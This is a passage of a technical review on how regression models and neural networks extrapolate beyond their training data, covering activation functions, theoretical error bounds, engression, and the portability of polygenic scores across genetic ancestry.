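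This leaves open how far away the last kink is and what slope the network has there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the networks' predictions become almost linear as soon as the inputs leave the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside that range always had an R-squared above 0.99. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to one over the distance.

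A ReLU network can be accurate far from its training data only if the target, like the network, is nearly linear along rays there. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions well and, with suitable training settings, also the sum of the absolute values of the inputs.

Networks with other activation functions, as these simple functions are called, extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues trained three small networks on $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, and all three fitted the training range almost exactly. Above $x = 3$, a ReLU network that continues in a straight line with the slope at that edge would predict about $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. The sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because the output of a sigmoid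 unit has an upper and a lower limit.

The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models. Its predictions grew on both sides of the training data, with slopes of 5.5 and −5.9. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but the network grew on both because some of its units slope upwards to the right and others to the left. At $x = 200$ the network predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

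A network can extrapolate when its form matches the function it is learning. Xu and colleagues found that networks with squared activations could extrapolate a quadratic function with two layers but not with four, because the extra layers produce higher powers. The choice of inputs also affects extrapolation. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes networks trained on one period of a sine wave, with either periodic or polynomial functions of $x$ as inputs. Their training errors were indistinguishable, but their predictions diverged outside the training interval.

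### Or they drift towards a constant

Other experiments seem to contradict the straight-line result. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks that take images or text as input. They compared normal test sets with increasingly unfamiliar ones, such as noisy photographs or sketches of familiar objects. The more easily a separate classifier could tell a test set from the training data, the closer the predictions came to one constant. That constant was roughly the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average training output. The pattern held across eight datasets, with exceptions such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

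Kang and colleagues attribute this to the way training tunes each layer's weights to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input therefore produces a weaker signal, which fades further from layer to layer, so the output depends mostly on the constants that the network adds at each layer. When the researchers computed the output from these constants alone, it was close to the best constant guess.

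The two findings are compatible, because they mostly concern different ways of moving away from the data. Consider a network with a single ReLU unit and the output

$$3 + 5\max(0,\; w\cdot x),$$

where the weight vector $w$ has length one. An input of length one that points along $w$ gives 8. Another input of the same length, but with only a tenth of it along $w$, gives 3.5, which is close to the constant. If that second input becomes a hundred times longer without changing direction, the output is 53. Kang and colleagues changed what the inputs looked like while their size stayed limited, as it must for pixels, and their proof assumes inputs of length at most one. Xu and colleagues followed inputs of unlimited length along a fixed direction.

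A network's design also affects how its output behaves far from the training data. Layer normalization rescales the numbers inside a layer to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removes most of the information about how large an input is. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that an infinitely wide network with at least one such step has a bounded average output, however far the input is from the data. Without it, there are training sets for which the output grows without limit. They suggest that Kang and colleagues saw no such growth because the conditions that cause it rarely occur with very many inputs.

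The guarantee limits the size of the predictions but doesn't make them accurate. In small tests with a linear and a quadratic target, networks with layer normalization levelled off where the target kept rising. Levelling off helped on a real problem, though, when Ziomek and colleagues trained models to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested them on larger ones.

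| Model | R-squared, smaller proteins | R-squared, larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network without layer normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Network with layer normalization | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The models score almost equally on familiar proteins, so those scores don't predict how the models rank on larger ones. The plain network did worse on larger proteins partly because it made extreme predictions. But XGBoost, whose predictions stay bounded because it cannot continue a trend, did no better, so bounded predictions alone don't ensure accuracy on larger proteins.

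No way of extrapolating is best for every target. The next table shows the errors at $x = 10$ for the earlier curve, $x + 0.1x^2$, if it continues and if the true output instead levels off at $x = 1$. The training data are the same in both cases, and the flexible models are assumed to fit the curve perfectly up to $x = 1$.

| Behaviour beyond the data | Prediction at $x = 10$ | Error if the curve continues | Error if it levels off |
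|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to all the data | 10.0 | 10.0 | −8.9 |
| Stay at the last level (trees) | 1.1 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Return to the average (Gaussian process, or a network that drifts to a constant) | 0.03 | 20.0 | 1.1 |
| Continue with the slope at the edge (ReLU network) | 11.9 | 8.1 | −10.8 |

### Missing terms that grow

Error rises sharply outside the training data when the model lacks a term that is small within the data but grows quickly beyond it. Doubling a large distance from the data multiplies the error by four if the missing term is a square, and by eight if it is a cube.

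*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) measures this growth by dividing the mean squared error in the new region by that in the training region. If the model's error is a polynomial of known maximum degree, one can calculate the largest possible ratio from the two regions alone, before measuring any outputs in the new one. In most of the paper's tests, the actual ratio grew roughly as a power of the distance.

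Error grew less for models built from a fixed set of waves. In one of the five systems it levelled off, and in another it barely grew. Each wave has a constant amplitude, so the error of such a model can grow only where waves that cancelled inside the data stop cancelling. The calculation depends on assuming the right form for the error. For the line above, an analyst who allowed only for errors up to the first degree would have missed the squared term.

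### A change of regime

Sometimes the true relation changes form beyond some point. Water heated at normal pressure stops getting warmer when it boils, and a program can slow down abruptly when its data no longer fit in the processor's fast memory. A model trained only on data from one side of such a point has no examples of how the relation behaves on the other side.

This need not be hopeless if the modeller picks the right quantity to predict. In a simple theory of magnets, the energy at temperature $T$ and magnetization $m$ is

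$$f(T, m) = a\,(T - T_c)\,m^2 + b\,m^4,$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive, and the magnet settles at the $m$ with the lowest energy. Above the critical temperature $T_c$ that is $m = 0$. Below it, the first term is negative and the lowest energy is at $m^2 = a(T_c - T)/2b$, so the material becomes magnetic. A model fitted to the magnetization above $T_c$ would see only zeros and would presumably go on predicting zero. The energy, on the other hand, follows one smooth formula on both sides, and its behaviour above $T_c$ contains the information needed below.

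Wei and colleagues tested this idea on five systems with a gradual transition. They trained models on one side of the transition and tested them on a region that extended across it. The table gives the mean absolute error in that region as a percentage of the standard deviation of the true values.

| System | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 7.8 | 5.5 | 28.8 |
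| Superconductor (laboratory data) | 11.9 | 5.4 | 23.1 |
| Electron in a vibrating crystal | 3.5 | 2.3 | 39.5 |
| Mixture of two substances | 2.4 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Fluid heated from below | 11.2 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

The Gaussian processes did well because they used kernels built for each problem from simpler ones, rather than a standard kernel whose predictions return to the prior mean away from the data. The network did better on the heated fluid, where the models trained on a churning fluid and had to predict a still one. In a still fluid, the temperature profile doesn't depend on the strength of the heating, so the network's tendency to level off happened to be right. But it misplaced the transition by 10.8%, compared with 2.1% for the Gaussian process.

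These results are encouraging for smooth physical quantities, but physical theory guided the choice of what to predict, and all five transitions are gradual. If a transition is abrupt, the old data may contain no trace of the new regime.

### Inputs that never varied

The third cause is an input that was constant throughout training. If a model $wx + c$ is trained only on cases where $x = 1$ and the output is 10, any $w$ and $c$ that add up to 10 fit perfectly. Training in small steps changes $w$ and $c$ by equal amounts, because both have the same effect on the error, so the difference between them never changes. The prediction for $x = 3$ therefore depends on their starting values. If both start at 0, they end at 5 and 5, and the prediction is 20. If they start at 3 and −1, they end at 7 and 3, and the prediction is 24.

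If an input is always zero in the training data, its weight has no effect on the training error and keeps its random starting value. This happens when a model describes chemical elements by lists of zeros and ones and an element is absent from the training set. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) shows that the problem also arises when inputs vary in step, so that some combination of them is constant. Adding random noise along the constant directions during training can control the weights that the data leave undetermined, but it reduces accuracy somewhat.

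*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that a network's output can change steeply in directions in which the training data never varied, and more steeply when the data varied in fewer directions. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks, which normally extrapolate linear targets well, made much larger errors outside the data when one input was fixed during training. Their theory guarantees accurate extrapolation of a linear target only if the training data extend in every direction from the origin.

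Held-out data from the same source cannot reveal stray weights on an input that was constant in training, because the input is constant there too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a broader form of this problem in medical imaging, language processing and other fields, where models with equally good held-out scores behaved very differently once in use.

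Training data may also vary each input on its own but never two at once. Suppose a laboratory has tested two drugs separately, at doses $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true effect is $x_1 + x_2 + c\,x_1x_2$. In every test one of the doses was zero, so the product was zero too, and the data fit any value of $c$. At a dose of 1 each, the combined effect is 2 if $c = 0$ and 5 if $c = 3$.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) shows that such interactions can be recovered under an extra assumption. The assumption is that random variation between cases adds to the combined dose before a curved response acts on it, rather than adding to the final output. A patient on one drug who happens to be unusually sensitive then responds much as a typical patient would to a higher combined dose, so the spread of outcomes in single-drug tests provides information about the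 response to both drugs together. The paper proves that, under this and some further conditions, single-drug data determine the effects of every combination of doses within the tested ranges. If the variation arises elsewhere, for example from errors in measuring the outcome, the spread does not provide this information.

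## How far any method can extrapolate

Chen and Xia proved that training data do not determine the relation outside the data's support, so no method can limit its error there from the data alone. Suppose a modeller knew the exact average price of every kind of house up to 250 square metres. Beyond that size, the relation could continue smoothly, or each further square metre could add a million dollars more than that. The two possible prices for a 400-square-metre house differ by 150 million dollars, so any prediction must be wrong by at least 75 million in one of the two cases.

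*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) classifies the assumption that such a prediction needs as a formula that holds everywhere, a property such as smoothness or periodicity that carries over from the support, or a known mechanism such as a physical law. Some assumptions help more than others. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) considers how far apart two functions can be at a given distance outside the support if they satisfy the same assumption and agree everywhere on the support. This gap is zero for straight lines but infinite for functions that only have to increase. For example, if we assume only that larger houses cost more, a 400-square-metre house must cost more than a 250-square-metre one, but there is no upper limit on its price. A method that predicts the midpoint of the gap guarantees an error of at most half the gap, and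 no method can guarantee a smaller one.

### Limits on the slope

If a relation changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its value at a distance $\delta$ outside the support is within $L\delta$ of its value at the edge, so the gap between the upper and lower limits is $2L\delta$. Suppose each extra square metre changes the price of a house by at most $4,000. According to the price formula, a ten-year-old house of 250 square metres, at the edge of the support, costs $540,000, so the limits for a house of the same age with 400 square metres are −$60,000 and $1,140,000. If larger houses also never cost less than smaller ones, the lower limit rises to $540,000. The midpoint is then $840,000, which happens to be the formula's prediction, and it is wrong by at most $300,000.

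Pfister and Bühlmann take the limits from the training data by assuming that slopes outside the support are no more extreme than those inside. The curve $x + 0.1x^2$ from the previous section has slopes between 0.8 and 1.2 on the interval from −1 to 1. Under this assumption, its value at $x = 10$ should be between 8.3 and 11.9, but the true value is 20 because the slope keeps rising. Applying the same assumption to the second derivative, which is 0.2 everywhere on this curve, gives a lower and upper limit of exactly 20. But if the true output levels off at $x = 1$, it is still 1.1 at $x = 10$, and both versions of the assumption give wrong limits even though the training data are the same.

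For a whole set of new inputs, the corresponding bound uses the Wasserstein distance between the training distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$. This is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the probability in $P$ to turn it into $Q$:

$$W_1(P, Q) = \min\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X - X' \rVert,$$

where $X$ follows $P$, $X'$ follows $Q$, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them up. Applying the slope limits to each pair and averaging gives

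$$\mathbb{E}_Q|g - \hat f| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P|g - \hat f| + (L_g + L_f)\, W_1(P, Q).$$

*Learning where to learn* (2025) uses a version for squared errors to decide where to collect training data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) derives a version in which the distance is under a square root, so small shifts matter more. If we ignore constants, a distance of 0.01 then allows an extra error of 0.1.

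The bound is weak for large shifts. Suppose every house in the second city is 50 square metres larger than its counterpart in the first, which makes the Wasserstein distance 50. If the true price and the model's prediction both rise by $2,000 per square metre, the bound allows the average error to increase by $200,000. The actual error does not increase, because the price and the prediction rise at the same rate. More training data cannot shrink the added term, which depends only on the slopes and the distance.

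Having more inputs makes this worse. Adcock and colleagues point out that stretching the range of each of $d$ inputs by a fraction $\delta$ produces a Wasserstein distance of roughly $\delta\sqrt{d}$, so a 10% stretch produces ten times the distance with 100 inputs as with one. They trained neural networks on a ten-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and tested them on wider input ranges. The squared errors were far smaller than the Wasserstein distances and kept falling as the training set grew.

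### Polynomials and sums of waves

If the true relation and the model are both polynomials of degree at most $n$, so is the error. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the interval from −1 to 1 is then at most $\varepsilon\, T_n(x)$ at any $x > 1$, where $T_n$ is the Chebyshev polynomial

$$T_n(x) = \cosh(n \operatorname{arcosh} x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z^n + z^{-n}\right), \qquad z = x + \sqrt{x^2 - 1}.$$

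| Degree | Largest growth at $x = 1.1$ | At $x = 1.5$ | At $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 62 | 362 |
| 10 | 42 | 7,600 | 262,000 |

The growth starts right at the edge: for degree 10, the limit has already doubled at $x = 1.01$. The polynomial in this case is

$$T_{10}(x) = 512x^{10} - 1280x^8 + 1120x^6 - 400x^4 + 50x^2 - 1.$$

Between −1 and 1, these large terms cancel and leave a value no larger than 1. Outside that range, the first term outgrows the others, so they no longer cancel.

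No polynomial $p$ of the same degree that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval can exceed $T_n$ at any point $x_0 > 1$. If one did, we could scale it down until it equaled $T_n$ at $x_0$. The scaled $p$ would stay strictly between −1 and 1 on the interval, where $T_n$ alternates between 1 and −1 at $n + 1$ points, so the two curves would cross $n$ times there. Counting $x_0$, they would agree at $n + 1$ points, which is impossible for two different polynomials of degree at most $n$.

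This is a worst case, and most errors grow less, but the training data cannot rule it out. The test for an $x^2$ term in the previous section can show that a degree is too low, but no test on the training data can show that it is high enough. For example, adding $0.001\,T_{10}(x)$ to the true relation changes every training output by at most 0.001, which moderate noise would hide, but changes the output at $x = 1.5$ by 7.6.

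Similar limits apply to sums of waves, a natural model for signals that vary over time. Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums*, considers a sum of $k$ waves with any frequencies, including frequencies too close together to tell apart. He proves that at a distance $\delta \le 1$ beyond the interval from −1 to 1, its size is at most a constant times

$$k\, e^{4k\sqrt{\delta}}$$

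times its overall size inside, measured by the square root of its integrated square. The best earlier bound, from 2019, had an exponent proportional to $k^2 \log k \cdot \delta$, which is much larger for many waves at a fixed distance. The proof removes the frequencies one at a time with a filter that never increases a weighted measure of the signal's energy, and then reconstructs the value outside from the pieces.

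If the true signal and the fitted model each contain at most $k$ waves, their difference contains at most $2k$, so the bound also applies to the error. A small error inside the interval therefore guarantees a small error just outside it, even if the model has the wrong frequencies. But the distance over which this guarantee holds shrinks as $k$ grows, roughly as $(\log k / k)^2$. Ignoring constants, that is about 5% of half the interval's width for ten waves and 0.2% for a hundred.

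Zhang also shows that the exponent is the best possible up to a constant factor, because sums of waves with nearly equal frequencies can approximate polynomials. For example, $200(1 - \cos 0.1x)$ differs from $x^2$ by less than 0.001 between −1 and 1, but the two separate far outside that range because the wave never exceeds 400. As with polynomials, we can learn from the data that a model needs more waves, but not that it has enough.

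### Analytic functions

Few real relations are exactly polynomials or sums of a few waves. A weaker assumption is that the relation is analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly around every point. Exponentials, sines and ratios of polynomials are analytic wherever they don't involve dividing by zero. The exact values of an analytic function on a short interval determine it everywhere it can be continued. But Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, explains that even slight noise in those values can cause arbitrarily large errors outside the interval, unless one also knows a limit on the function's size in some region of the complex plane, where inputs can have an imaginary part.

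With such a limit, the best achievable accuracy follows from a theorem by Demanet and Townsend (2016) in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*. Suppose that a modeller has evenly spaced readings between −1 and 1, each wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the function is analytic and no larger than $Q$ inside an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1. The sum of the ellipse's two semi-axes, $\rho$, measures how smooth the function is. With enough readings, a least-squares polynomial of the right degree has an error of at most

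$$C\,\frac{Q}{1 - z/\rho}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{Q}\right)^{\alpha(x)}, \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \frac{\log z}{\log \rho},$$

with $z$ as in the Chebyshev formula and a factor $C$ that depends only weakly on the noise. The exponent $\alpha$ falls from 1 at the edge of the data to 0 where the ellipse crosses the real line, at $x = (\rho + 1/\rho)/2$.

The exponent $\alpha$ comes from balancing two errors. A polynomial of degree $M$ leaves out the higher terms of the function. Their coefficients shrink like $\rho^{-n}$ while the Chebyshev polynomials grow like $z^n$, so the missing terms contribute an error of about $Q(z/\rho)^M$. The noise grows to about $\varepsilon z^M$. Raising the degree reduces the first error but increases the second. The two are equal when $\rho^M = Q/\varepsilon$, and substituting this value of $M$ into either gives $Q(\varepsilon/Q)^\alpha$.

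The function $1/(1+x^2)$ is smooth for every real $x$, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary inputs $i$ and $-i$. The ellipse cannot include those points, which limits $\rho$ to $1 + \sqrt 2$, so the theorem applies only up to $x = \sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. The table uses $Q = 1$ and omits the constants and the factor $1/(1 - z/\rho)$.

| $x$ | True value | Exponent $\alpha$ | Error from noise of one in a million | Noise level needed for an error of 0.01 |
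|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1.2 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.02 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 | $8 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.80 | $10^{-123}$ |

At $x = 1.4$, the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, about $10^{-16}$, would be enough to cause an error larger than the true value. Noise of one in a million requires a polynomial of degree 15 and about a thousand readings. More readings don't help if their errors can take any values up to $\varepsilon$. But if the errors are independent and random, the fit averages them out, and the extrapolation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of readings.

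No other method does better in general. Demanet and Townsend construct a function that meets essentially the same smoothness conditions and stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero across the range of the data, but grows outside it at the rate in the theorem. If every reading is zero, the true function could be either this one or zero.

More specific knowledge can overcome the limit. Someone who knew that the relation had the form $a/(b + x^2)$ would need to estimate only two numbers, and the noise would hardly matter even at $x = 10$. *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025), a survey of an algorithm that fits ratios of polynomials, says that extending functions beyond their data often works surprisingly well in practice, given how pessimistic the bounds are.

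How far a method can extrapolate also depends on the shape of the region where the function is analytic. Trefethen studies functions known at one end of a long strip in the complex plane. If the strip is two units wide, the number of correct digits falls by a factor of ten for every 1.47 units along it, so getting one correct digit at a distance of 6 requires more than 10,000 correct digits at the start. Functions that are analytic everywhere, with a limit on how fast they grow, are easier to extrapolate. Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018), in *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, consider readings whose signal gets weaker with distance from the centre. The best method's reach grows roughly with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so reducing the noise $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ only about doubles it. Beyond that is what they call a forbidden region, about which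 the readings contain essentially no information.

Training data give some evidence about $\rho$, because the coefficients of a fitted Chebyshev series should shrink at a rate set by $\rho$. But this evidence stops once the coefficients fall below the noise, and the noise could hide a small kink that makes the function non-analytic. Confidence that the function is analytic usually has to come from theory. For instance, the solutions of many differential equations are known to depend analytically on the equations' parameters.

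### Smooth functions of many inputs

The one-dimensional results suggest that extrapolation should be hopeless with dozens of inputs, but Adcock and colleagues prove that it can be easier in one respect. In their setting, every input ranges from −1 to 1 in training and from $-\omega$ to $\omega$ in testing. The function must be analytic well beyond the training box, and it must be smoother in some inputs than in others, so that most inputs have only a simple, gentle effect. A number $p$ between 0 and 1 describes how quickly the remaining inputs become smoother, with a smaller $p$ for a faster change. If $\omega$ is below a limit that depends on $p$ and on the overall smoothness, then the error anywhere in the larger box falls with the number of training cases $m$ as

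$$m^{\,1 - 1/p},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term for noise. For $p = 1/2$ the error falls as $1/m$. This is the same rate as inside the training box.

They call this a blessing of high dimensionality. With one input, the error of a polynomial fit inside the data shrinks exponentially as the degree rises, but limiting the noise outside the data means giving up that exponential rate. With many inputs, the error inside the box shrinks only as a power of $m$ anyway, so limiting the noise sacrifices less speed. The function is also so smooth in most inputs that low degrees are enough for them, and low-degree polynomials grow slowly outside the data. For a suitable choice of $k$ polynomial terms, the difference between two fits anywhere in the larger box is at most $\sqrt k$ times its root mean square in the training box. Unlike the Wasserstein bound, this one multiplies the error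 inside the data instead of adding a fixed amount to it, so the error outside can go to zero when the error inside does.

The guaranteed distances are modest. For one test function with 32 inputs, the theorem guarantees a rate close to $1/m$ only if the larger box is at most 4% wider than the training box, and it does not guarantee convergence beyond 34%. In experiments, the error of a practical polynomial method was still falling with more data when the box was 80% wider. This method used no information about the larger box, whereas the procedure in the theorem does and would be impractical to run.

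Ordinary neural networks also improved with more data, but more slowly outside the training box. On a formula for an electrical circuit with six inputs, their error fell as $m^{-0.4}$ inside the box and as $m^{-0.19}$ over a box 30% wider. Halving the error therefore took about six times as much data inside the training box and 38 times as much over the wider one. The theorem covers only specially constructed networks, and Adcock and colleagues caution that good results on particular functions don't determine the worst case.

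Noise still limits accuracy. If every training output may be wrong by up to one in a million and $p = 1/2$, the theorem guarantees an error of at most about one in ten thousand, ignoring constants. The training data also cannot confirm that the function stays analytic beyond the box. If a circuit component fails above a voltage that the training data never reach, the theorem doesn't apply.

### Using the spread of the outcomes

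The assumptions so far concern only the average output for each input. Engression, the method that Shen and Meinshausen propose, also uses the variation around that average. It relies on the same noise assumption as the drug-combination method of Šola and colleagues, that the random variation $\eta$ enters before the curved response $g$,

$$y = g(x + \eta), \qquad \text{rather than} \qquad y = g(x) + \eta.$$

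An example with a single drug shows how this helps. Suppose the effect is the square of the effective dose, and the effective dose is the dose given plus a patient's sensitivity, which ranges from −1 to 1 with a median of zero. A trial covers doses from 1 to 2. At a dose of 2, the median effect is 4. The most sensitive patients show the same effect at a dose of 1, so their sensitivity must be equivalent to one extra unit of dose. At a dose of 2, these patients show an effect of 9, so the median effect at a dose of 3, which the trial did not test, must also be 9.

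If measurement errors could instead be as large as 1, the effects at a dose of 2 would range from 3 to 5, and we could infer nothing from them about higher doses.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression recovers $g$ as far beyond the data as the noise extends, provided that the response is curved and always increases, and that the noise is symmetric and independent of the input. More noise therefore allows extrapolation further from the data. Under the same conditions, methods that fit only the average or a single quantile have an infinite gap immediately outside the support. The average effect is harder to predict than the median because, at a dose of 2.5 for example, it depends partly on patients with an effective dose of 3.5, which is beyond anything in the trial.

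In practice, engression trains a neural network that takes the input $x$ and a random number $u$ and produces a simulated outcome $h(x, u)$. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,|y - h(x, u)| - \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,|h(x, u) - h(x, u')|,$$

where $u'$ is a second, independent random number. The first term rewards outcomes close to the real ones. The second rewards variety, without which the network would learn only the median. In simulations with training inputs up to 2 and noise that reached about 2 further, the predicted medians were nearly exact up to about 4 and then began to drift. Ordinary networks with the same architecture scattered widely as soon as they left the data.

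Shen and Meinshausen also ran 590 tests on pairs of real variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. In each, they trained on the lower or upper part of one variable's range and tested on the rest. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above the best method's in the same test. The neural networks' errors are averaged over 18 settings.

| Method | More than 30% above the best | More than double the best |
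|---|---|---|
| Engression | 14% | 2% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Neural network, least squares | 60% | 21% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |

These results are strong, but they are not clear evidence for the noise assumption. The tests predicted each variable from the other for nearly every pair, and the assumption cannot hold exactly in both directions unless the relation is a straight line. Linear regression often came second, probably because many of the relations were close to straight outside the training range. Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression settles on a straight line in a simple case where the noise is actually added to the output. Some of its advantage may therefore come from predicting a straight line when its assumption fails.

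Researchers can partly check the noise assumption against the training data. If variation enters before the response, outcomes should be more spread out where the curve is steeper, so a curved relation with a constant spread contradicts the assumption. But a spread that follows the slope does not prove the assumption, because measurement errors that grow with the dose could produce the same outcomes. Šola and colleagues note that neither their implementation nor the original enforces all the conditions in the proofs, so the software offers no extra protection.

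## Error measured against distance in genetics, chemistry and weather forecasting

The guarantees in the previous section rest on assumptions that training data cannot confirm, so researchers have to measure how fast error grows in their own field. Geneticists sort people by how much their DNA differs from the training sample's, then compare prediction accuracy at different distances. Chemists and weather researchers have often sorted test cases by outcome instead, and asked how well models predict molecules with extreme properties or record heat. Sorting by outcome strongly affects the results, because even an ideal forecast underpredicts the outcomes that turn out highest.

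### Polygenic scores and genetic distance

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height, from a person's DNA. Human genomes differ at millions of places, called variants. Most variants come in two versions, and each person carries zero, one or two copies of the rarer one. Geneticists estimate from a large sample how much the trait rises or falls with each copy, then add up the estimated effects. Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026), in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, write the score as

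$$\text{score} = \sum_j \hat\beta_j\, G_j,$$

where $G_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ and $\hat\beta_j$ is the estimated effect of one copy. Two copies of a variant worth 0.3 centimetres and one copy of a variant worth −0.2 centimetres add 0.4 centimetres to a height score. The score is a weighted sum, like the house-price formula, but it can have thousands of inputs.

Most variants in a polygenic score are only markers that people tend to inherit together with a nearby variant that affects the trait, and the strength of this link differs between populations. Some variants are also common in one population and rare in another. Saunders and colleagues tested scores for smoking and drinking, estimated mostly from very large samples of people of European ancestry, on participants in an American health study. The scores explained 36% as much of the variation in people of Latin American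 ancestry as in people of European ancestry, 22.5% as much in people of East Asian ancestry and 3.8% as much in people of African ancestry.

Such groups have no clear borders, and many people don't fit into any of them. Ding, Hou and colleagues therefore calculated a genetic distance for each person in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (2023). They trained scores on 371,018 people whom the UK Biobank, a large British health study, labels white British, and applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles biobank. They summarized each person's DNA in 20 numbers that capture the main patterns of variation in the training sample, and defined genetic distance as the straight-line distance from the training average in these numbers.

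The correlation between distance and accuracy averaged −0.95 over 84 traits. Accuracy also declined with distance within groups that researchers usually treat as uniform. Among people of European ancestry in Los Angeles, predictions were 14% less accurate for the most distant tenth than for the nearest tenth. For height, predictions for the most distant tenth were as accurate as those for the nearest tenth of Hispanic Latino participants.

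The accuracy in this correlation is a calculated quantity. Let $g$ be a person's true genetic value, the sum that the score would give if all the effects were known exactly. Ding and colleagues define the accuracy for that person as

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{expected variance of } g \text{ that remains after training}}{\text{variance of } g \text{ before training}}.$$

The calculation uses the person's DNA and what can be inferred from the training data about each variant's effect, but not the person's height. If all variants have small, normally distributed effects, the remaining variance is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training data, much as in least squares. A strong correlation with distance therefore largely follows from the model. The calculation also assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, and Ding and colleagues call the result an upper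 bound on the true accuracy.

At least for height, the average trend also appears in measured data. When the Los Angeles participants were divided into 20 groups by distance, the squared correlation between score and measured height fell as distance increased (correlation −0.92).

The relation was weakest for lipoprotein A, a particle in the blood, with a correlation of −0.71. Only a few variants influence it strongly, and a distance computed from the whole genome is a poor guide to those few. The score for neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, had a more serious problem because it omits a variant that strongly affects neutrophil counts in people of African ancestry. The variant is rare in the training sample, so it barely varied in training. In Los Angeles, measured counts fell slightly with distance while the scores rose.

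### Expected error and realized error

In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimated effects for 15 measured traits from 336,923 people in the UK Biobank and tested the scores on 69,500 others. On their distance scale, the average person in the training sample is at 1, Han Chinese people from Beijing average about 102, and Yoruba people from Nigeria average about 193.

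For height, average accuracy in groups of 278 people with similar distances declined almost steadily as distance increased, which agrees with Ding and colleagues. But distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual squared errors, even when Wang and colleagues fitted a flexible curve.

A correlation of −0.95 and a share of 0.51% look incompatible, but a small calculation shows that both can be true. Suppose a trait has a variance of 1, and the score explains 25% of it in people close to the training data and 5% in people far away. The expected squared error is 0.75 for the first group and 0.95 for the second. The squared errors of individuals vary widely around these averages, because some people happen to be close to their predicted height and others are not. If the errors are normally distributed, the variance of the squared error is twice the square of its average, or 1.125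 in the first group and 1.805 in the second. With half the people in each group, the share of the variation that distance explains is

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + \tfrac12(1.125 + 1.805)} = 0.7\%.$$

In this example, distance completely determines the expected error, and the score loses four-fifths of its explanatory power between the two groups. Yet distance explains less than 1% of the variation in individual squared errors. If errors are normally distributed around zero, no measure known in advance can explain more than a third of that variation.

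Wang and colleagues note that the earlier work concerned expected uncertainty, whereas theirs concerns the actual error of each person's prediction. Averaging over 278 people removes most of the chance variation, so a group can show a clear trend that is nearly invisible in individuals. Li and colleagues found a similar difference for materials, where density tracked average error but not the error of each case. Genetic distance can therefore help decide how wide a margin of error to report for a person's predicted height, but it can't identify the people whose predictions are badly wrong.

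In the newer study, a measure of how deprived a person's neighbourhood is explained more of the variation in squared error than genetic distance did for most of the 15 traits. For 11 of the traits, average error rose with deprivation. Both measures face the same noise, so noise is not the only reason genetic distance did not explain more. People can differ from the training sample in their circumstances as well as their DNA, and genetic distance measures only the difference in DNA.

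The two studies' results differ more seriously for immune traits. For white blood cell counts, Wang and colleagues found that group accuracy dropped to near zero at a short distance from the training sample. They then re-estimated the variants' effects in people outside the training sample but still fairly close to it. For lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, 31.7% of the variants had an effect in the opposite direction from the original estimate, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat that is about equally heritable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the genetics of immunity evolves quickly because diseases differ between places and periods. If so, the variants' effects on these traits are not the same in everyone, and an accuracy calculated by assuming that they are will be too high.

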